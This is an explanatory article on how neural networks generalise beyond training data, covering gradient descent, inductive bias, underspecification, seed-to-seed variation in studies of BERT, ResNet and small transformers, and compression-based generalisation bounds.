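# How neural networks generalise beyond their training data, and why it matters which internal solution they learn

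## How networks are trained, and the claim that they are grown rather than programmed

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. How it does this depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, changing them little by little until the network's outputs on a collection of examples come close to the outputs its developers want. Generalisation is how the network then performs on inputs that were not among those examples. The purpose of training is to produce a network that can handle such inputs, since one that could handle only its training examples would be no more useful than a lookup table.

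Two networks can do equally well on the training examples and behave differently elsewhere. For a large network, many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so something other than the data must determine which of them a training run ends with. Researchers disagree about whether this is a bias towards functions with short descriptions, the geometry of the space of possible weights, or the path that training takes through this space. They also disagree about whether finding out which solution a network has learned requires looking inside it, or whether enough testing will do. This matters in practice because people use networks in situations that the training data did not cover. In AI safety, the particular worry is a system that behaves well in every test for a reason that stops holding later.

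### Training, step by step

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Developers choose how the units are arranged, called the architecture, before training begins. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares adjusting the weights during training to turning knobs, like the temperature knob in a shower, with the direction and amount of each turn depending on the size of the error.

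The loss is a number that measures error, or how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. For numerical outputs, a common choice is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next in the text.

Gradient descent is the method that lowers the loss. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

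new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Suppose a model has a single weight w, outputs wx, and is trained on one example, x = 2 with correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76. A second step moves w to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3. Large networks are trained with the same arithmetic, applied to billions of weights at once. To save time, each step usually computes the slope from a small batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

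Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so changing the seed gives a different run with the same architecture, data and loss. Researchers can also vary the starting weights and the order separately. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a study of how such choices affect a network's behaviour on unfamiliar input, using five seeds for the starting weights and three for the data order.

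A low loss on the training examples may mean only that the network has memorised them. Developers therefore keep some examples back and test the network on those. The held-back examples normally come from the same source as the training data, called the training distribution, so this test measures in-distribution performance. An off-distribution test uses inputs of a kind that the source does not supply. For a network trained on daytime photographs, new daytime photographs are an in-distribution test and night-time photographs are an off-distribution test. Good results on the new daytime photographs rule out mere memorisation, but they do not show how well the network handles night-time photographs.

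### Why learning needs a preference

Training data alone never determine how a learner should label an input it has not seen. Suppose each input has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible inputs, and the training data label six of them "yes" or "no". Each of the remaining two could have either label, so four complete labellings fit the data perfectly. For each unseen input, two of these labellings give "yes" and two give "no". A learner with no preference among the four has no reason to choose either label. More examples would reduce the number of unseen inputs, but the learner would still have no reason to choose either label for those that remained.

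Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of the labellings to the others, and no learner can generalise without it. The no free lunch theorem formalises this point. In the version given in Yao's (2019) notes on *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, every learner does worse than random guessing on some function. Yao notes that machine learning still works because the functions people want to learn are not drawn at random from all possible functions, and quite general assumptions, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar labels, often suffice.

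Often enough, though not always, and a very small model shows how the assumption can run out. Let a network sort photographs of cows from photographs of camels using two cues. The first cue, x₁, is 1 if the animal is shaped like a cow and −1 if it is shaped like a camel. The second, x₂, is 1 if the ground is grass and −1 if it is sand. The model outputs

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and should give 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. In the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so the only inputs are (1,1) with label 1 and (−1,−1) with label −1. The squared errors on the two add up to 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. In the plane of possible weights this condition describes a whole line of perfect solutions.

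Given a new photograph of a cow on sand, (1,−1), the model outputs w₁ − w₂. The weights (1,0), which use only the animal's shape, give 1. The weights (0,1), which use only the ground, give −1, and (0.5,0.5) gives 0, which favours neither label. For any number t, the weights ((1+t)/2, (1−t)/2) have zero loss and output t on this photograph. The training data determine the sum of the weights but do not constrain their difference.

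Even a million more photographs from the same source would leave the same line of solutions, and every point on it would score perfectly on an in-distribution test. Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels does not help either, because the point (1,−1) is at distance 2 from both training inputs. A single labelled photograph of a cow on sand would force w₁ − w₂ = 1 and hence the weights (1,0). Without one, the solution depends on the inductive bias of the training procedure. With plain gradient descent, the point on the line where training stops depends on where it started.

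Training is underspecified when the training data and the loss do not single out one solution. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason developers cannot predict a trained system's properties, since the many settings of the weights with low loss may include some that solve the problem in qualitatively different ways.

### The bracket task

Two linear weights are too few to hold anything one would call an algorithm. Li and colleagues use a richer case, which keeps the same structure. The network receives a string of opening and closing brackets and must classify it as true or false. Two rules are of interest:

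- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, in whatever order.
- The nesting rule accepts a string if, in addition, no point in the string has more closing brackets than opening ones before it. This is the ordinary notion of brackets that match up.

In its version of the task, *Patterning* (2026) treats a string as a path that goes up one step at each opening bracket and down one step at each closing bracket. The counting rule requires the path to end at the height where it started. The nesting rule also requires that it never go below that height.

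The experimenters then leave out of the training data every string on which the rules disagree, such as ")(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Each training string is either properly nested, such as "(()())", which both rules accept, or has unequal numbers of the two brackets, such as "(()", which both reject. Li and colleagues train on a million such strings, half of each kind and none longer than 40 brackets. A network that follows either rule can classify all of them correctly.

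Strings like this are common among those with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Six of the sixteen strings of four brackets have equal numbers, and only two of those, "(())" and "()()", are nested. The other four, "())(", ")(()", ")()(" and "))((", never appear in training. The share that is not nested grows with length. Among strings of twenty brackets with equal numbers, one in eleven is nested, so the rules disagree about ten in every eleven.

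Li and colleagues score the left-out strings by the nesting rule, so a network that rejects them all gets a perfect score. That choice reflects what the experimenters want, and nothing in the training data indicates it. Someone who wanted to teach counting could have used the same million strings.

### Equal loss, equal function, equal algorithm

Three claims about a pair of networks are easily confused: that the networks have the same loss, that they compute the same function, and that they compute it with the same algorithm. A network that follows the counting rule and one that follows the nesting rule can have the same loss, but their outputs differ on ")(", so they compute different functions.

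Two networks that both follow the nesting rule may still work differently inside. One way to check nesting is to keep a tally, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and to reject the string if the tally ever falls below zero or does not end at zero. Another is to delete every adjacent pair "()", repeat until none remains, and accept the string if nothing is left. The two methods agree on every string, but their steps have little in common. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives a related mathematical result for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention patterns set how much each position in the text draws on each of the others. In a restricted class of two-layer transformers that handle nested brackets, these patterns can vary so freely that they do not, on their own, reveal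 what the network computes.

Networks that use the same algorithm compute the same function, and networks that compute the same function have the same loss, but neither converse holds. Training loss therefore cannot show whether a network has learned to count brackets or to check their nesting, although a test on ")(" can. No test of outputs can distinguish keeping a running tally from deleting pairs, because the two methods give the same output on every input. This last distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the network will output, unless a later change, such as further training, affects the two mechanisms differently.

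Real networks seldom reach zero loss, and two networks with the same nonzero loss can make mistakes on different examples, so equal loss need not mean equal behaviour even on the training data. There is also no sharp definition of when two networks use "the same algorithm". Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights, but nobody would call the result a new method. Whether a larger change counts as a new method depends on how finely one describes what the network does.

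Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that networks generalise differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ. Taken narrowly, this claim is hard to deny, since networks with different outputs must compute something differently. From it they draw the contentious conclusion that people who care about behaviour in new situations must study a network's internal structure as well as its test results.

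### "Grown" networks

Neural networks are often described as grown rather than programmed, because developers do not choose among these solutions directly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah describes the architecture as a scaffold and the training objective as a light towards which the network's internal machinery grows.

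The claim that networks are grown is part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument about catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". According to a review in Lawfare, they regard this feature of general-purpose AI as a core source of danger. Alexander Atanasov, a doctoral student in theoretical physics at Harvard, made a similar comparison in 2026 without drawing that conclusion. Europa Press quotes him as saying that deep-learning models are not algorithms written by hand as a set of rules, and have much more in common with an organism cultivated in a laboratory.

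Part of this claim is literally true, because nobody writes the rule that the network follows. In the cow-and-camel model, a programmer writes the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the squared error and the step that updates the weights. None of this code specifies whether to classify by shape or by ground. If training ends with the weights at (0,1), the program sorts animals by the ground they stand on, although the code contains no such instruction and nobody planned it.

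The phrase is less helpful about what remains unknown. Trott, who has used the metaphor himself but has mixed feelings about it, points out that people know a language model's training objective and the method for adjusting its weights. Where the developer publishes them, people also know the data, the final weights and every arithmetical operation that leads from input to output. They don't know why learning to predict words brings certain other abilities with it, or how the weights produce those abilities. Trott complains that "grown, not made" doesn't convey these two gaps, which a plain sentence could.

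Something that is grown can still be explained. Atanasov made his remark about a study in which he and his colleagues exactly solved a simplified model of learning, using ridge regression, a variant of the ordinary statistical method for fitting a line to data. He also argues, with Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, that a theory of training, internal representations and final weights is already emerging. Olah reports in the Lex Fridman Podcast that some internal parts, such as detectors for curves, recur often in different vision networks. If that holds widely, the structure that grows is less arbitrary than the comparison to an unpredictable plant suggests.

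The metaphor is weakest on the role of the data. An acorn contains most of the plan of an oak, but a network's random starting weights contain no plan for a translator or a chess player. The same network can become either, depending on its training examples. In this respect the training data are closer to the genome than to water and sunlight. Olah's image gives them no separate role. Amodei does say in a footnote that developers set the broad type of data, along with the architecture and the training algorithm. Pedro Domingos had already given data a larger role in 2012, when he compared machine learning to farming in a passage that *A few useful things to know about machine learning* (2014) reproduces. Farmers combine seeds with nutrients to grow crops, he wrote, and learners combine knowledge with data to grow programs.

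Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the choice of data as an indirect form of programming. To align a model, meaning to get it to try to do what people want, companies train it on examples of instructions carried out well, or on human judgements about which of two answers is better. In their account, all such methods work by changing the effective distribution of the training data. They compare AI development with industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get a desired product, except that AI developers can forecast the loss but not the exact properties of the result.

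The bracket task shows how indirect this programming is. A developer who wants the network to learn nesting can add ")(" to the training data with the label "false", and a network that only counts will no longer fit the data. But a network that counts and has memorised ")(" as an exception will fit, and it will still accept "))((". One extra photograph was enough in the cow-and-camel model only because a model with two weights can't memorise exceptions. A large network can memorise many, so each added example rules out only the solutions that get it wrong, and inductive bias determines which of the rest the network learns.

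## How much behaviour can differ when training performance is equal

In the cow-and-camel model, the seed sets the starting weights, and these determine the output on a new kind of photograph, a cow on sand. The output for that photograph is w₁ − w₂. Gradient descent never changes this difference, because the slope of the loss is the same for both weights and so every step changes them by the same amount. A run that starts from the weights (0.9, 0.2) reaches zero loss at (0.85, 0.15) and outputs 0.7, which is nearer to "cow". A run that starts from (0.2, 0.9) reaches zero loss at (0.15, 0.85) and outputs −0.7, which is nearer to "camel".

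This could be a quirk of the example, since real networks are far larger and real datasets are rarely so ambiguous. To check, researchers have trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and compared the runs on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### One hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started with BERT, a language model already pretrained on a large body of general text. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time training it further on the same smaller dataset, MNLI, to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs started from identical BERT weights. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

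On an in-distribution test of 9,815 sentence pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The runs also gave mostly the same answers. Two runs agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average, and there were 6,526 pairs that every run got right and 526 that every run got wrong.

The off-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like these, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would give 50%. When the first sentence had an extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

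The large spread appeared in only one of the six main HANS categories, the pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy in that category ranged from 5% to 55%, so none of the 100 runs handled it reliably. When the first sentence of a pair was passive, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", no run got more than 4% right. So something that all the runs shared, whether MNLI, the pretrained weights or the architecture, pushed most of them towards the shortcut, and the seed affected how much they relied on it.

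### Stress tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image recognition, medicine and other applications in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish two reasons a network can fail in a new setting. Sometimes the training data reward the wrong cue. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Ink was informative on the training distribution, so every well-trained copy of the network should use it and fail in the same way on unmarked skin. In other cases training is underspecified, as it was for the cows and camels, and copies that differ only in their seed should fail to different degrees.

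D'Amour and colleagues trained a network several times, checked that the copies scored almost equally on held-back data, and then gave them all a stress test. A stress test is a set of inputs designed to check a property that the network needs in use. Some stress tests split ordinary test data into groups, for example by patients' skin type. Others change the inputs, for example by adding noise, or alter a single input in a way that should not change the answer. They treated a spread in stress-test scores as evidence of underspecification if it was large, standard scores did not predict it, and it reflected consistent differences between the copies rather than chance.

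The vision experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, fine-tuned from a single set of pretrained weights. One stress test used ImageNet photographs with digital damage at its most severe setting. Another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in varied surroundings and positions. The table gives the copies' average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

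| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied in accuracy more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as much on ObjectNet. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images predicted its accuracy on damaged ones weakly at best, so a developer could not find the robust copies by keeping those that scored best on ordinary images. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies varied less on pixelated images and more on images with altered contrast.

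The medical case was a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies from different random starting weights, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera had only 287 test images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the team found that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). They also compared the calibration of two copies, which is how closely a network's predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. The two copies' calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. A clinic with the new camera would therefore get different risk estimates depending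 on which copy it used.

A small test set can make copies of a model look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small dataset of sentence pairs. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but real differences in quality accounted for an estimated standard deviation of only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Noise from the test set therefore explained most of the apparent variation in the smaller model but little of it in the larger one.

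The method can also miss underspecification. If every run of the cow-and-camel model started from (0, 0), every run would end at (0.5, 0.5), even though the data would still allow the whole line of solutions. Disagreement between copies about an input, beyond noise, therefore shows that the training data did not settle the answer, but copies may agree only because they share an inductive bias. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a conservative indicator.

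McCoy and colleagues suspected that their BERTs would have varied even more if they had repeated the pretraining as well. D'Amour and colleagues followed this up by pretraining five copies of the larger BERT from different seeds and fine-tuning each 20 times. Results on stress tests for this kind of sentence task depended on the pretraining seed too.

### Straight lines between solutions

A wide range of scores could mean that the runs learned one strategy more or less well, or that they learned different strategies. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated this with the 100 BERTs that McCoy and colleagues had trained. Their method was to blend the weights of two networks, A and B:

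blended weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

As α rises from 0 to 1, the blended network moves in a straight line through weight space from B to A. Juneja and colleagues measured its loss on held-out MNLI data, increasing α in steps of 0.1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks lie in the same basin, a region around a low point of the loss. A rise in between means that a barrier separates them.

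The presence or absence of a barrier between two networks does not prove whether they behave differently. For example, suppose a model with weights a and b outputs abx and is trained on the single example x = 1, with correct answer 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function with zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), outputs 0 and has a loss of 1. In the cow-and-camel model, (1, 0) and (0, 1) give opposite answers on a cow on sand, yet every point on the line between them has zero loss. Experiments are needed to find out whether barriers coincide with differences in behaviour.

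Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 BERT networks into two groups using only the barriers between them on MNLI data. On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the smaller group of 12 networks averaged 9.6% and the other 88 averaged 30.1%. Neither group had the intended solution. The smaller group treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The larger group was sensitive to sentence structure, but it tended to use a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies each clause inside it. Under that shortcut, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept.

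The researchers found two such groups again in 100 BERTs fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, and they also tracked these networks during training. Some networks near the boundary drifted into the larger group, while those well inside either group moved further in. This suggests that most networks in the smaller group would have stayed there even with longer training.

The two groups of MNLI networks were only nearly equal on the standard test, where the larger group averaged 84.4% and the smaller 83.9%. Juneja and colleagues argue that this gap is too small and too indistinct to explain the split on HANS. The barriers between the groups block only straight paths, and the researchers easily found curved ones along which the MNLI loss stayed almost constant. Performance on HANS got worse along these curved paths, so there are other solutions with about the same MNLI loss that do worse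 on HANS than the ones training found.

The pattern was weaker on a third task and in another model. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, one network out of 48 accounted for all the substantial barriers. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, did much better than BERT on the word-overlap pairs and showed no clear groups.

### How the training data tilt the outcome

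MNLI was not designed to be ambiguous, so it is hard to say what in it favours one strategy over another. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small networks from scratch on data they fully controlled. The main task was to turn a statement into a question. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the two rules give different questions. Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" As in the bracket task, the training questions included only cases where both rules give the same answer.

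The training data also contained statements that the network simply had to repeat. These gave no direct evidence of how to form a question, but they strongly affected which rule the network learned. Most of the 50 runs learned the grammatical rule when every statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, but none of the 50 did when no statement had one. Every run in both conditions scored 100% on held-back questions of the kind seen in training.

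Qin and colleagues then mixed the two sorts of statement in different proportions, again with 50 seeds for each mixture. Some runs settled, ending at either 100% or 0% accuracy on the questions that separate the rules. With certain mixtures, such as one in which 10% of the statements were of the simpler sort, some seeds settled at 100% and others at 0%. Other runs never settled, and their accuracy on these questions rose and fell throughout training. The loss and the standard test score stayed steady, so a developer watching only those would have missed these changes.

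The variety of sentence structures among the repeated statements also affected what the networks learned. With fewer than five distinct structures, they memorised how to treat those structures and could not extend the rule to others. Between about five and 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the networks reliably learned the grammatical rule. The seed therefore made the most difference when the data were mixed or only moderately varied, and little difference when the data clearly favoured one solution. These networks had at most six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not hold at larger scale.

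The way the examples are presented can have a similar effect. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to carry out a procedure step by step, then gradually removed the written steps from the training data until the networks had to give the answer directly. One procedure was counting with a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 5, a running state of 3 and an input of 4 give a new state of 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. On off-distribution sequences, whose inputs added up to unusual totals, accuracy fell as the networks did more of the steps internally.

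Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the networks can learn a shortcut that processes many inputs at once and no longer goes through them in order. With 25 random inputs between 0 and 4, the total is usually between about 35 and 65, so a network that adds up all the inputs and then looks up the remainder gets little practice with totals outside that range and might get them wrong. A network that updates the state step by step never needs a number above 8. The experiment is evidence that one task can have solutions that generalise differently, but it doesn't measure how much chance matters, because it compares stages of training and not seeds.

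### Whether larger models converge

However, some evidence supports the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable. If large models all converged on the same solution, differences between runs would be a problem only for small models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite this work to support their view that learned algorithms may reflect structure in the world rather than accidents of a particular model, though they also cite Chughtai and colleagues (2023) as evidence against that view.

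Even if two networks learned similar representations, they could still behave differently. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces. Two networks can both represent the animal and the ground in a photograph, while one classifies the photograph by the animal and the other by the ground. The 100 BERTs began fine-tuning with identical representations and still scored very differently on HANS.

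van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide data on both representations and behaviour. They studied 50 pretraining runs of language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. To examine the representations, they trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information out of them, and this worked about equally well whichever seed they used. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was also consistent across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss had spiked during training.

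The individual answers were much less consistent. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two runs always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. Kappa reached about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there, so the runs became less alike even though they ended with similar scores. On a four-option test with chance agreement of 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small make many mistakes, and some of the disagreement may just be different guesses on questions none of them could answer.

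Measurements on larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) covers eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds on many benchmarks, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Accuracy on one benchmark, HellaSwag, and the models' success at predicting text were both fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests an extra phase of training on artificial data and includes a smaller check with three seeds. The runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of general tasks but differed by up to 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The extra phase improved performance on BLiMP with some seeds and harmed it with others.

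Fine-tuning can add further variation. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation of accuracy across five seeds reached about 4.3 percentage points on one language task (a variance of 18.22). *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews earlier work on language models and describes pretraining as broadly stable with occasional outlier runs, but also cites evidence that trained models keep detectable traces of their seed.

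Some failures, however, do not depend on the seed. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20,910 models by Delétang and colleagues, in which the type of architecture predicted how well a model generalised off-distribution. Some types never generalised on certain tasks, no matter how long they trained, so runs with different seeds may agree and all be wrong.

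### How far the small-model results carry over

The experiments establish that networks can have nearly equal scores on familiar data and very different ones on unfamiliar data, and no result at larger scale rules this out. It is less clear how large the difference usually is. The range from 0% to 66.2% comes from one model from 2018, one fine-tuning dataset and one kind of sentence, and RoBERTa's better results suggest that longer pretraining removes much of that weakness. The all-or-nothing results of Qin and colleagues come from data built so that exactly two rules fit. A modern language model's training text is so large and varied that it probably includes many sentences that fit only one of the two rules, so it should determine how the model forms English questions. It may not determine how the model behaves in situations that are rare in that text, but none of these studies measures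 that.

Most measurements on larger models do not address the question directly, because they compare runs on general benchmarks, where a difference may mean that one run learned more than another. The literature lacks a repeat of the HANS experiment on a large modern model, with many runs that perform equally on familiar data and a test on which known strategies give different answers. Cost and access are both obstacles. Van der Wal and colleagues note that another group had trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from different seeds, but had not released the intermediate versions. Developers who train only one copy of a model cannot estimate from it how differently another copy would have behaved.

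## The view that a preference for compressible functions explains generalisation

All 100 BERTs generalised in-distribution whatever their seed, scoring about 84% on held-back sentence pairs. This needs explaining because a large network could fit its training examples and give arbitrary answers to everything else, and far more functions do this than generalise. One explanation is that training tends to find functions with short descriptions, which is an empirical claim. It is a theorem that such a function, if it fits many examples, will rarely fail on new inputs from the same source.

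### Networks that can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained the same networks again with every label replaced by a random one. Random labels have no connection to the photographs, so a network can fit them only by memorising. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. On new photographs, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The team used the same training settings for both, and fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

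Classical learning theory explains generalisation by the limited capacity of a network's model class, which is the set of functions the network can compute with some setting of its weights. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best function in the class matches random labels on average. Another, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If capacity is low compared with the number of examples, training error and true error must be close for every function in the class. But Inception can fit random labels, so its Rademacher complexity is near the maximum and the theory puts no useful limit on the gap between the two errors. Capacity is also the same whichever labels the network trains on, so it cannot explain why the network generalises when trained on true labels but not when trained on random ones.

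The usual methods of discouraging overfitting did not account for the difference either. Randomly cropping the photographs and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Architecture had a larger effect. A network with 1.74 million weights, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, also fitted the true labels perfectly without these methods, but scored 52.39% on new photographs.

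### A bound based on description length

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old mathematics already resolves the puzzle. This mathematics gives each function its own guarantee, rather than one guarantee for the whole class of functions.

To derive the guarantee, take a single function chosen before anyone has seen the data. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new input, and its training error is the fraction it mislabels among n examples drawn independently from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the sample is misleading:

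chance that (true error − training error) exceeds g ≤ e^(−2ng²)

Training chooses a function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. Suppose that a binary code, fixed in advance, gives every candidate function a codeword, and that no codeword is the beginning of another. Allow a function whose codeword has C bits a failure chance of δ × 2^(−C). In any such code the values of 2^(−C) add up to at most 1, so the chance that the guarantee fails for any function is at most δ. Setting e^(−2ng²) equal to δ × 2^(−C) and solving for g gives

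true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

for all the functions together, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a function that takes 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) to describe has a C ln 2 of about 69,315, while ln(1/δ) is only 4.6. The formula gives a gap of about 0.19, so a function of this length with no training errors has a true error of at most 19%. For a function that takes 100,000,000 bits, the gap is about 5.9. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a network with a billion weights has the same guarantee as a small one if both compress to the same length.

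Unlike capacity, this bound distinguishes Inception's two runs. Under any code, a function that reproduces random labels from ten classes takes on average at least log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits per example to describe, so the gap the bound allows is at least 1.07 for any number of examples. Real labels follow patterns, so a function that fits them may have a much shorter description. Wilson cites a 2017 study by Dziugaite and Roy that found this contrast on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where a related bound was informative for real labels and vacuous for noisy ones.

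The ideal value of C is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general procedure can find this length, but the size of any compressed file that stores the network gives an upper limit. One can therefore train a network, compress it, and put the compressed version's size and training error into the formula. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used such a bound in 2022 to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Inception's measured error without the extra methods was 14.25%, so this guarantee is not far from what good networks achieve.

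### Distributions over weights and flat minima

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument from a single function to a distribution over weights. One chooses a prior distribution P before seeing the data and, after training, a second distribution Q concentrated on weights that fit the data. The bound applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q. It has the same form as the bound for a single function, except that the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from P, replaces C ln 2, and the logarithmic term changes slightly.

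Suppose P is uniform between −1 and 1 for a single weight. If any value in an interval of width 0.5 works equally well, Q can be uniform over that interval, and the divergence is ln(2/0.5), or 2 bits. If the weight has to lie in an interval of width 0.002, the divergence is ln(2/0.002), or about 10 bits. For a million such weights, the totals are 2 million and about 10 million bits.

Flat minima are expected to generalise because their weights can be specified in fewer bits. At a flat minimum, the weights can move some way without increasing the loss much, so they need less precision.

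Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that flatness depends on how the weights are scaled as well as on the function. In the previous section's model, which outputs abx and is trained on x = 1 with correct answer 1, the weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. Adding 0.1 to b changes the output from 1 to 1.1 at (1, 1), but from 1 to 2 at (10, 0.1), so the loss rises to 0.01 in the first case and to 1 in the second. Many real networks also allow this kind of rescaling, since multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Rescaling can therefore make a minimum much sharper without affecting generalisation.

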